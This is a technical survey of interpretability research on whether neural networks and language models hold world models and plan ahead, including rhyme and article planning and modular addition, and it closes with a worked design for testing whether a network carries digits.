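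An imperfect agent can take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the better one's. The two chances add up to 1, so the worse one must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For δ = 0.2, this minimum is 0.44, and the agent still has to switch at 7. For δ = 0.5, it is 0.33, and the agent could switch at 6, 7 or 8. More presses narrow the range because the proportion of openings varies less around 0.7 as the number of presses grows. Each press adds two sub-goals, reaching the lever and getting the right outcome, which is why accuracy improves with depth.

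The result fails for agents that only pursue goals for the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to open the door, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind place no useful limits on the probabilities.

They also tested the method on a trained agent in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

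### What the model is for, and where it sits

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. It also doesn't locate the model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a related earlier theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent represents the model internally.

For example, an agent could store, for each lever, the number at which it should switch bets. That number is the probability in another form, so the theorem holds, but the agent might have no procedure for using it to predict a series of events. Richens and colleagues argue that the model must be in the activations of any sufficiently capable agent, since the activations determine its choices. But the proof combines choices made for many different goals, and a single forward pass only has to handle one goal. So a probe could fail to find the full model in any one pass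 without contradicting the theorem.

The bets are also unusual goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that because the bets have no deadline, an agent can do as well as possible on them by moving at random after its first action. It only has to work out which bet is better. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

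Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe, provided δ is below one half. One odd consequence is that the agent's choices reveal the probabilities even when every state looks the same to it. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover a model of what the agent will observe, using resets to return it repeatedly to the same situation.

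An agent's policy for a single ordinary goal reveals much less about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that perfectly maximises one fixed reward. If nothing is known about the environment beforehand, the agent's policy carries exactly n log m bits of information about it, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model has 1,900 independent probabilities. This quantifies the intuition behind the corridor that an agent with a fixed goal only needs the right action for each state.

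Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that one failure rate covers every goal. They prove that if an agent chooses only by its present state and goal, and is less than perfect, some sufficiently deep goal will push it past any failure rate below 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it makes the promise of unlimited accuracy at unlimited depth look empty for such agents. They propose judging each probability separately, using only goals that depend on it. For δ below one half, the error is then at most

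1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

An agent can then fail badly in one part of its environment without invalidating the guarantee elsewhere. However, their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge but can't discover unknown facts about the environment. The experiment by Richens and colleagues partly answers the same objection, since their method worked on an agent that failed at some goals, but they tested it in only one small environment.

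The theorem by Richens and colleagues does improve on older arguments, because it at least guarantees that an agent has information about what actions do. They argue that the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, shows only that the controller must respond to each state in a fixed way. That could mean responding the same way to every state.

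### Measuring goal-directedness

Langosco and colleagues proposed measuring goal-directedness by testing whether the pursuit of some reward explains an agent's path better than a fixed policy does. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location scored above 0.999 for goal-directedness, while the path of an agent that got stuck scored 0.07. The measure can distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but it uses only behaviour.

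*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, was asked to walk to a goal square in text-based grids of up to 15×15 squares. It did worse on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance.

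Keys did distract the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in agents rewarded for opening chests, which kept collecting keys they didn't need after training with few keys and many chests. Arghal and colleagues suspect that their model associates keys with progress in games.

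A wrong move might also be sensible given a mistaken picture of the grid. To check, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. One probe, a small neural network, identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its estimate of the goal's position was less than two squares off on average. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. Some of this agreement may be chance, because two of the four possible moves are often good on an open grid.

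They also used a probe to decode the model's upcoming moves. It predicted the next move with 42% accuracy before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% after. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it.

The causal evidence is much weaker than for the cheese network. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a grid with the goal or the agent in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map did not change the moves. The model may store the same information in many places, or it may not use the copy that the probes read.

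## Planning a word ahead in language models trained on ordinary text

Most of the networks described so far learned from data that researchers had built around a single task. Ordinary text contains a few similar tasks, in which the right word depends on one that comes later. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" in English depends on the first sound of the next word. A language model that has read "Someone who handles financial records is" and is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first.

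Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested language models on 458 descriptions like this one, of professions and everyday nouns. The right article was "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without any information about the next word. A correct "a" is therefore very weak evidence of lookahead. "A" is also the more common article in English, and a model needs some information about what is coming to depart from that default and write "an" in the right places. For this reason, they report recall separately for each article, meaning the share of items needing that article for which the model wrote it.

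A model can get even the "an" items right without having planned a particular noun. It could have learned that "an" tends to appear with descriptions of bookkeeping, or it could represent only that the next word starts with a vowel. "A" isn't always a mistake either, since the model might be about to write "a certified accountant".

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

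1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word, and the word isn't the very next token.
2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because a model can predict "is" without representing the capital.

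Many earlier studies treated a model as planning if a probe could decode its future output. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. They also tested this objection by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced an animal. From the activations at the end of the prompt, a probe could predict which of four common animals the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. But when they replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the new sentences contained the different animal, and most kept the original one. The sentences also did little to prepare for a particular animal, since the words before "fox" in a phrase like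 "a small, curious fox" would suit many others.

The second condition also distinguishes this kind of planning from pre-caching, because a representation of "accountant" is immediately useful for predicting "an". Myopic training could therefore teach a model to choose the right article, so the small myopia gap in GPT-2 is not evidence against this kind of planning.

### Choosing "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never wrote "an". Recall for "an" increased with size across the three larger models, which had 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but only the largest exceeded 0.8.

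A second task, on choosing between "is" and "are", makes it unlikely that the small models just didn't know the answers. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is", because one dog remains. Small models wrote "are" and then gave the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use its result in time to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find out how the models chose the article. A transcoder is a separate network that reproduces the output of a model's feedforward step using many units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable concept each, so researchers can label them and trace how they affect one another and the model's output.

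In the 14-billion model, the example works roughly like this:

1. At the word "is", the description has activated features for accounting and for the word "accountant".
2. These activate features that promote "an".
3. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen searched automatically for features like those in the first step. On items that a model got right, they set these features to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct article on "an" items and had almost no effect on "a" items. On items that a model got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which greatly raised the probability of "an" where it was correct. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features didn't help.

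The two tests complement each other. General damage to the network could explain the effect of the deletions, but it would be unlikely to correct mistakes, as multiplying a feature by five did. That multiplication is an unnatural change, though, and shows only that the noun can influence the model's choice of article. The deletions are better evidence that it normally does. Both interventions mainly affected the "an" items, as we should expect if "a" is the default.

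The boost also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. When these models failed on an "an" item, far fewer features for the coming word were active than when they succeeded, so their main weakness seems to be that they don't always retrieve the noun early enough.

These tests measured the article, so they mainly test backward planning. To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen activated the noun features in the middle of unrelated children's stories, and the models often went on to write the noun.

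### Other explanations for the article

The features for a planned noun affect the choice of article mostly through other features, presumably the ones that promote "an" when the noun is "accountant". They could also affect it directly. A feature's output is a vector, and the vector for "accountant" might point partly in the direction that raises the score of "an". Together with a general tendency to write some article at that point, this would be enough to produce the right one. Hanna and Ameisen tested for this direct effect by changing the noun features while holding all other features fixed. Deleting the noun features then did less harm than when the other features could change, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

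Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single two-word unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found the same kind of mechanism before "is 1", which is a much less plausible unit. This weakens the objection, but "there is 1" is also a common sequence.

A third explanation is that the model links the description directly to the article, without using the noun. The deletions show that the noun features contribute, but Hanna and Ameisen found that only a modest share of the influence on the output passes through them. They think much of the rest comes from the model recognising that the sentence needs an article at all. Their tests don't rule out that some of it comes from a direct link between descriptions and articles.

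Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, recall of the feminine "la" never exceeded 0.6, and changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because few of them were active. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. On a set of ten sentences, replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

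### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

An article comes just one word before its noun, but a writer of a rhyming couplet may choose the last word of the second line before writing the rest of that line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

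Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise, combining cues about sound and meaning when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" and "habit" features also promoted the word "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit". When they also injected a feature for "green" at the line break, the model could end the line with "green". The same change at other positions had no effect.

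They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line usually changed to suit it. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the second line originally ended in "the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" injected it ended in "a lone white rabbit".

This meets both conditions, since the features affect the final word and the words leading up to it. It is less clear how often the model does this, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features. The 70% figure shows that the model can write towards a word once a researcher has inserted it, but not how often the model chooses one by itself.

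### Qwen-3 finds the rhyme late

Hanna and Ameisen ran a larger test on Qwen-3, using 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, or about 80% when matching vowels also counted. But it mostly seemed to begin the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, from which the model retrieved the sounds to rhyme with.

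Interventions support this account. Strengthening the line-ending features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens sooner. Weakening them cut rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly.

To test for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those of a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, so Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the new wording prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and had the models complete each while still pushing them towards the new rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often with both lines. The altered wording did little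 to set up the new rhyme, so the second condition was not met.

They did find hints of planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in children's stories, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes adapted its wording to fit the word. For example, it wrote "had a recurring dream" when they activated the feature for "dream". But at most 10% of these outputs made sense, contained the word and had wording adapted to it.

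Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already reported a similar contrast with Claude. Their test requires that a feature promote a later word, and that suppressing the feature change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later word. They gave the carrot line to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features passed the test. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model appears to have improvised.

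The same model sometimes passed the test when writing code. In one problem, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After the list's name, the model could either close the bracket or write a comma and specify the sorting rule. A feature promoting the later "1" was active before the comma, and suppressing it made the model close the bracket. Like "an", the comma is the right choice only if the model is going to write something in particular afterwards.

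Their criteria may be too loose. In another problem, the supposed planning feature for a "2" in a formula was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt, where the model can hardly have worked out the formula yet. A feature can affect a later word and the text leading up to it without being a plan for that word.

### Larger models and a disagreement

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to a more positive conclusion than Hanna and Ameisen. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning universal, even in the smallest. They computed the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added that difference at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in every model.

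But in most models, it worked well only at the last word of the first line. Changing that word's representation is much like changing the word in the prompt, and a model that looks back for the rhyme only when producing the rhyming word would respond the same way. So this result is weak evidence of planning.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence for backward planning. They gave a model the second line it had written for a couplet, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to finish the line. For instance, they tested whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would write "trick", which rhymes with "brick" in the missing first line. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. If the researchers had pushed a model towards a different rhyme when it wrote the line, it tended to return to that rhyme instead.

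Maar and colleagues may disagree with Hanna and Ameisen partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still look up the rhyme there, which could hide a small contribution from the wording of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive, but it may pick up themes as well as rhymes. Lines ending in "-ight" are often about night and light, so a push towards the average of such lines could make the whole line more about night even if the model hasn't chosen its last word.

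The researchers found a similar effect on articles. Pushing a model from "eye" towards "heart" as the answer to a question made "an" less common and "a" more common. But the push used the average difference between questions with those answers, which may include information about the article as well as the noun. A small test on "is" and "are" deals with this problem better. On a question whose answer was 3, pushing the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 towards 1 made it write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead of pushing the model, it never answered 1. So the push had changed the planned number as well as the verb. This was their most striking example, and the effect was much weaker on most questions.

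Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined where models of up to 70 billion parameters store the rhyme. A linear probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word, and in the largest models it did clearly better than a probe one token later. Ma and Rui then copied activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as "fear" in place of "fright", into either the last word of the first line or the line break. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme when they copied activations in all layers at once.

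| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, used the rhyme information at the line break. In the other models, a probe could read the rhyme there, but changing it had almost no effect. In the largest Gemma, the rhyme seems to move from the last word to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between this model and the others is too large to be a sampling accident.

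Size alone can't explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed no sign of it. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their result concerns forward planning. The line-completion test by Maar and colleagues gives some evidence that this Gemma model also plans backward. They also found that the model still planned fairly well when they blocked later attention to the line break but left the last word available, so the line break isn't its only source for the rhyme.

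There is less public evidence about the largest commercial models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model translates an activation into text and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from it. The method indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" before reaching that word. But the method is a form of decoding, which isn't enough to establish planning by Hanna and Ameisen's standard. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include invented details.

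### Realism and strictness

If a language model chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming, it learned to do so from ordinary writing, where choosing between "a" and "an" is a tiny part of what it has to predict. A toy task can't show that models learn to plan without being trained on a test of planning, because its designer has made planning worth learning.

The drawback of using models trained on ordinary text is that researchers know little about what the training data contains. Bachmann and Nagarajan could count the possible orders of a graph's edges and work out when memorisation was feasible, but nobody can do this for Qwen-3 and descriptions of accountants. Hanna and Ameisen chose tasks that were probably in the models' training data, because models tend to do better on familiar material. Dictionaries and careers guides contain many sentences like theirs, so a model may have memorised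 some of the phrases it needs. Memorisation is less likely for their couplets, because they had a language model write new first lines. The carrot couplet has been public since March 2025, so later models may have memorised it.

Researchers also lose some of their best controls, because they can't easily retrain a large model with one source of error removed, as Wu and colleagues did with the sum of sines, or vary the training data to see when the strategy appears. There is also rarely a single right answer, since a model that writes "a" before "professional accountant" has made no mistake, and a couplet can end in many different words.

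Invented words would make memorisation much less likely, but defining them in the prompt would let the model look them up there. For example, a prompt could explain that "olfer" is the word for someone who sorts buttons, then continue "Someone who sorts buttons is". If we replaced "olfer" with "molfer", a model that looks ahead should switch from "an" to "a". Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the word is already in the prompt from their counts, because they can't tell whether the model is planning the word or attending to one it has already read.

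## How the cases compare, and how to design such a task

The seven cases differ in how firmly anyone could argue that a strategy was necessary, and in what training produced.

| Task | Strategy sought | Why the task seemed to require it | Did training find a solution? | Was it the expected one? | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of sines | Pre-caching | Too little capacity to compute ten sines at once | Yes | Yes | The same network fails when trained without later losses |
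| Path-star graphs | Lookahead | The first step depends on the goal | Not with the original training | Probably, after changes to training; not when the graph was in the weights | Accuracy rises from chance to nearly 100% when the training changes |
| Trees and graphs | Search | New graphs each time, with known shortcuts removed | Yes, on small graphs | Partly: climbing on trees, merging sets on graphs | Swapping activations between trees that share the predicted node does no harm |
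| Permutations | Step-by-step state tracking | Limits on what a fixed depth can compute | Yes, up to about the training length | No: networks grouped the permutations | Probes and patching both show reach growing exponentially with depth |
| Sokoban and chess | Planning | Strong play seems to need it, without proof | Yes | Largely in Sokoban, partly in chess | Writing a new route into the Sokoban network redirects the agent |
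| Mazes and moved goals | Goal representation | A fixed habit fails if the goal varies | Yes, but often not for moved goals | Partly: habits of location remained | Editing the cheese's location redirects the mouse |
| Articles and rhymes | Choosing a later word first | The right word depends on a later one | For "an", only in larger models | Yes for "an", mixed for rhymes | Changing features for the noun changes the article |

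Arguments about what information a task requires held up best. For example, the first step of a path depends on the goal, however the network is built. But these arguments show only what information a network has to use, not how it computes the answer.

Training may fail to find a strategy even when the task requires it, as on path-star graphs. That failure now looks less like a limit of the architecture. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that ordinary left-to-right transformers learned the task perfectly when they also had to predict the edge list in the prompt, though this took a lot of data. It is unclear why this helps, but it may be because each node in the middle of an arm appears in two edges, so predicting the list rewards a network for connecting them. In the informal experiment on triangle symmetries, the opposite change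 helped, and networks composed the elements in order only when the loss counted just the final answer. A designer should therefore vary which tokens count towards the loss before concluding that a network can't learn a strategy.

A task can also require a result without requiring a particular procedure for computing it. A network must determine which branch reaches the goal to find a path, and the cups' final order to follow them. In both cases, networks did this by combining partial results in parallel.

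Moving information from the prompt into the weights can remove the need for a procedure. This happened with the memorised graph, whose embeddings already placed the nodes of each arm close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that this kind of memory retrieves edges only approximately, unlike a lookup table. A designer who wants to study chains of lookups could put new facts in every prompt, or ask questions that can't be answered from closeness alone, such as whether two nearby nodes share an edge.

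### Two ways to add on a clock face

Even a simple task can have several solutions. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms for it. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, 30° apart if there are twelve.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers on the circle. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of their positions and doubles its angle. This works because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre.

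| Sum | Clock | Midpoint's angle | Doubled | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 0° + 30° = 30°, so 1 | 15° | 30°, so 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° + 90° = 390° = 30°, so 1 | 15° | 30°, so 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 + 9 | 120° + 270° = 390° = 30°, so 1 | 195° | 390° = 30°, so 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 30° + 210° = 240°, so 8 | None | None | 0 |

The last row shows the Pizza algorithm's weakness. When two numbers are opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle is closer together on another.

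The algorithms also need different operations. The Clock multiplies coordinates, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary neurons compute absolute values easily.

Zhong and colleagues, working with 59 numbers, predicted that a Pizza network's score for the right answer would depend on how far apart the two inputs were, and that a Clock network's score would not. A transformer with its attention fixed at a constant matched the Pizza prediction. When they kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that transformer's outputs, while the Clock formula explained 75%. A standard transformer looked like a Clock. Both kinds were fully accurate. Only about a third of the one-layer networks they trained arranged the numbers in circles.

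*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later disputed that these are two algorithms, treating both as versions of one method related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after dividing by 7 and 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. In this account, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and the overlap between several groups leaves one number.

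Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They compared hundreds of trained networks and found that the first layer's neurons encoded the same disc of midpoints with either kind of attention. The network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock also had the disc.

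This dispute weakens the pair as evidence that training finds different algorithms for one task. The permutation networks are now a better example, since only some of them computed parity separately. The dispute also shows that whether two procedures count as the same depends on the level of detail, so a designer has to choose that level before comparing networks.

### How many explanations fit one network?

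Behaviour and activations together may still be consistent with many explanations. For example, exclusive or is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and we can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on this function and tested both formulas. Both passed the causal tests perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways. The paper also found 85 circuits in the network that each computed the function alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

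The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. The number fell when one network had to learn several functions at once, up to about four. This suggests asking a network several questions that depend on the same internal variable.

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task that required copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. The tests detected the difference in six networks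 that used separate components for the two rules.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a network handles every example the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task can work poorly on another, so an average over examples may describe a method the network never uses.

Interventions can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their values with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed and showed no sign of carrying information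 about the particular city.

In a second experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons that could switch an answer and tested all 4,096 subsets. In a question about *The Lion King*, for instance, the answer switched from "Scar" to "Simba". A few neurons were often enough to switch the answer. In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group switched it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so.

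### A worked design: does a network carry?

Suppose we want to know whether a network adds as children do at school, carrying from one column to the next. It reads two four-digit numbers and outputs only the first digit of their sum. The thousands digits are between 1 and 4, so the sum always has four digits. For example:

2478 + 3526 = 6004
2478 + 3521 = 5999

Changing the last digit changes the first, which seems to require carrying through every column. The prompt lists the columns from right to left, as 8 6 7 2 4 5 2 3, so that a network can carry as it reads from left to right.

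We ask for only one digit to avoid the problem seen in the path-star graphs. If the network also had to write the other digits, teacher forcing would show it the correct 6, and it could infer that the hundreds had carried because 2 + 3 is only 5.

**Stating the strategy as internal variables.** In school addition, the internal variables are the carries out of the units, the tens and the hundreds. The answer is the sum of the thousands digits plus the hundreds carry, so the task forces a network to use the information in that last carry. The claim that the network carries column by column is stronger, because it implies that the network computes each later carry from the one before it. The disagreement over planning in rhymes shows why designers should separate such claims early.

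**List the rivals and their costs.** The table counts steps after the network has added the digits in each column.

| Method | Steps in sequence | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Carry column by column | 3 | A small calculation per column |
| Find the leftmost lower column that doesn't add up to 9, and check whether it reaches 10 | 1 | One attention head |
| Add 100 × hundreds, 10 × tens and units, and check whether the total reaches 1,000 | 1 | Two neurons, precise enough to separate 999 from 1,000 |
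| Memorise which columns are below 9, equal to 9 or above 9 | 1 | 27 entries |
| Memorise the digits | 1 | 1,000,000 entries |

The claim that the task requires a particular procedure is false, and we can tell this without training a network. Longer numbers would rule out the tables, but finding the leftmost column would still take one step. The experiment can still show which method a network learns. Li and colleagues used this approach on permutations, where searching only for step-by-step tracking would have found nothing.

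**Task designers should calculate how well shortcuts would score, then balance the data.** A network that adds the thousands digits and never carries is right about half the time, so the baseline is 50%, even though there are eight possible answers. The example of the coin that never moved shows why this calculation should come first.

With random digits, the hundreds column alone determines the carry 90% of the time. To balance the data, we can make each of the three lower columns determine the carry equally often, with a carry in half the cases. The digits in each lower column to the left of the deciding one add up to 9, and the digits to its right are random. The table gives each shortcut's accuracy in per cent.

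| Shortcut | Random digits | Deciding column balanced | Columns to its right also controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never carry | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Read only the hundreds | 95.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Read the hundreds and tens | 99.6 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Carry if more columns are above 9 than below | 75.7 | 84.3 | 75.0 |

Balancing against the first three shortcuts made the fourth stronger. To weaken it, we make the columns to the right of the deciding one all high or all low, equally often, whether or not there is a carry. No rule that reads only two of the lower columns can then beat 83.3%. We should also report accuracy separately for each deciding column, because a network that ignores the units column gets only 50% where that column decides. The experiments on random graphs showed the need for this kind of breakdown.

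However, balancing makes memorisation easier. The units digits determine the answer in only 9,000 arrangements of the lower digits, which give 144,000 prompts when the thousands digits are included. A million balanced examples would contain about 90% of those prompts. We therefore keep a tenth of the 9,000 arrangements out of training and use them for testing.

**Training several networks** reduces the chance of missing a method that only some runs learn. If a third of runs learn a method, the chance that no run learns it is 30% with three runs and 2% with ten. Li and colleagues tried up to 12 orderings of the same data on the permutation task, where the algorithm varied from run to run.

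**The task needs controls.** The sum of sines shows why it helps to train a network that can't use the strategy. Here, that control is a one-layer network, which has too few layers to do three carries in sequence. If it learns the task, a deeper network's success isn't evidence of carrying. A second control network gets blanks in place of the units digits. If it scores clearly above 83.3%, the data contain a shortcut we missed.

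As a control, we use the same prompts but ask for the sum of the thousands digits without the carry. A probe for carries should do worse on a network trained this way. This comparison matters more here than it did for Wu and colleagues, whose linear probes couldn't compute a sine. A linear probe can compute a carry from the digits by checking whether their weighted sum reaches a threshold. The graph experiments give another reason for controls, since an analysis found path merging even in a network that mostly gave wrong answers.

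**The designer should write down the predictions.** The two example sums have the same tens digits, 7 and 2, so their activations at the tens position should differ meaningfully only if the network has moved information there from the units.

| Test | Column by column | Leftmost column | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the tens position from 2478 + 3526 into 2478 + 3521 | 5 becomes 6 | Stays 5 | Stays 5 |
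| Stop the answer position from reading the units directly | No effect | Guesswork where the units decide | Guesswork where the units decide |
| Add noise when the lower columns total 1,000, and when they total 1,080 with the same carries | Equal harm | Equal harm | More harm at 1,000 |

As a control for the first test, we copy the tens position from 2478 + 3527, which also carries, into 2478 + 3526. The thousands digit should stay 6. Grouping the columns would look much like carrying here, and we would need longer numbers to tell the two apart.

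We also fix the pass marks in advance. For instance, we might count a network as carrying column by column only if it is at least 99% accurate for every deciding column, the first copy changes the answer in at least 90% of prompts, and the control copy changes it in at most 5%. Yavuz wrote down decision rules before each step and listed every later change. This helps because a definition chosen after the results is easy to fit to them, as the question of whether the Sokoban network searches shows. If a network matches none of the three columns, it is probably using a method that nobody listed.

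## How far the results carry over to naturally trained systems

Suppose a network trained on the addition task passed every test for carrying column by column. Its success could support four claims:

1. A transformer can carry column by column.
2. Training on suitable data leads a transformer to do so.
3. Copying activations between prompts reveals carrying in a network that carries.
4. Large language models trained on ordinary data carry column by column when they add.

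One network is enough to show that a transformer can carry digits when adding. Larger transformers can too, since in principle they could contain a copy of the small one. The claim about training holds only for similar data, losses and network sizes, and the claim about copying activations holds only for networks that store carries in a similar way. All three claims could be true even if language models add by some other method.

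A proof that no transformer of a given depth can do something also applies to a commercial model of that depth, as long as the model meets the proof's assumptions. But if a small network fails to learn a strategy, a larger network, or the same one trained differently, may still learn it.

### What ordinary text rewards

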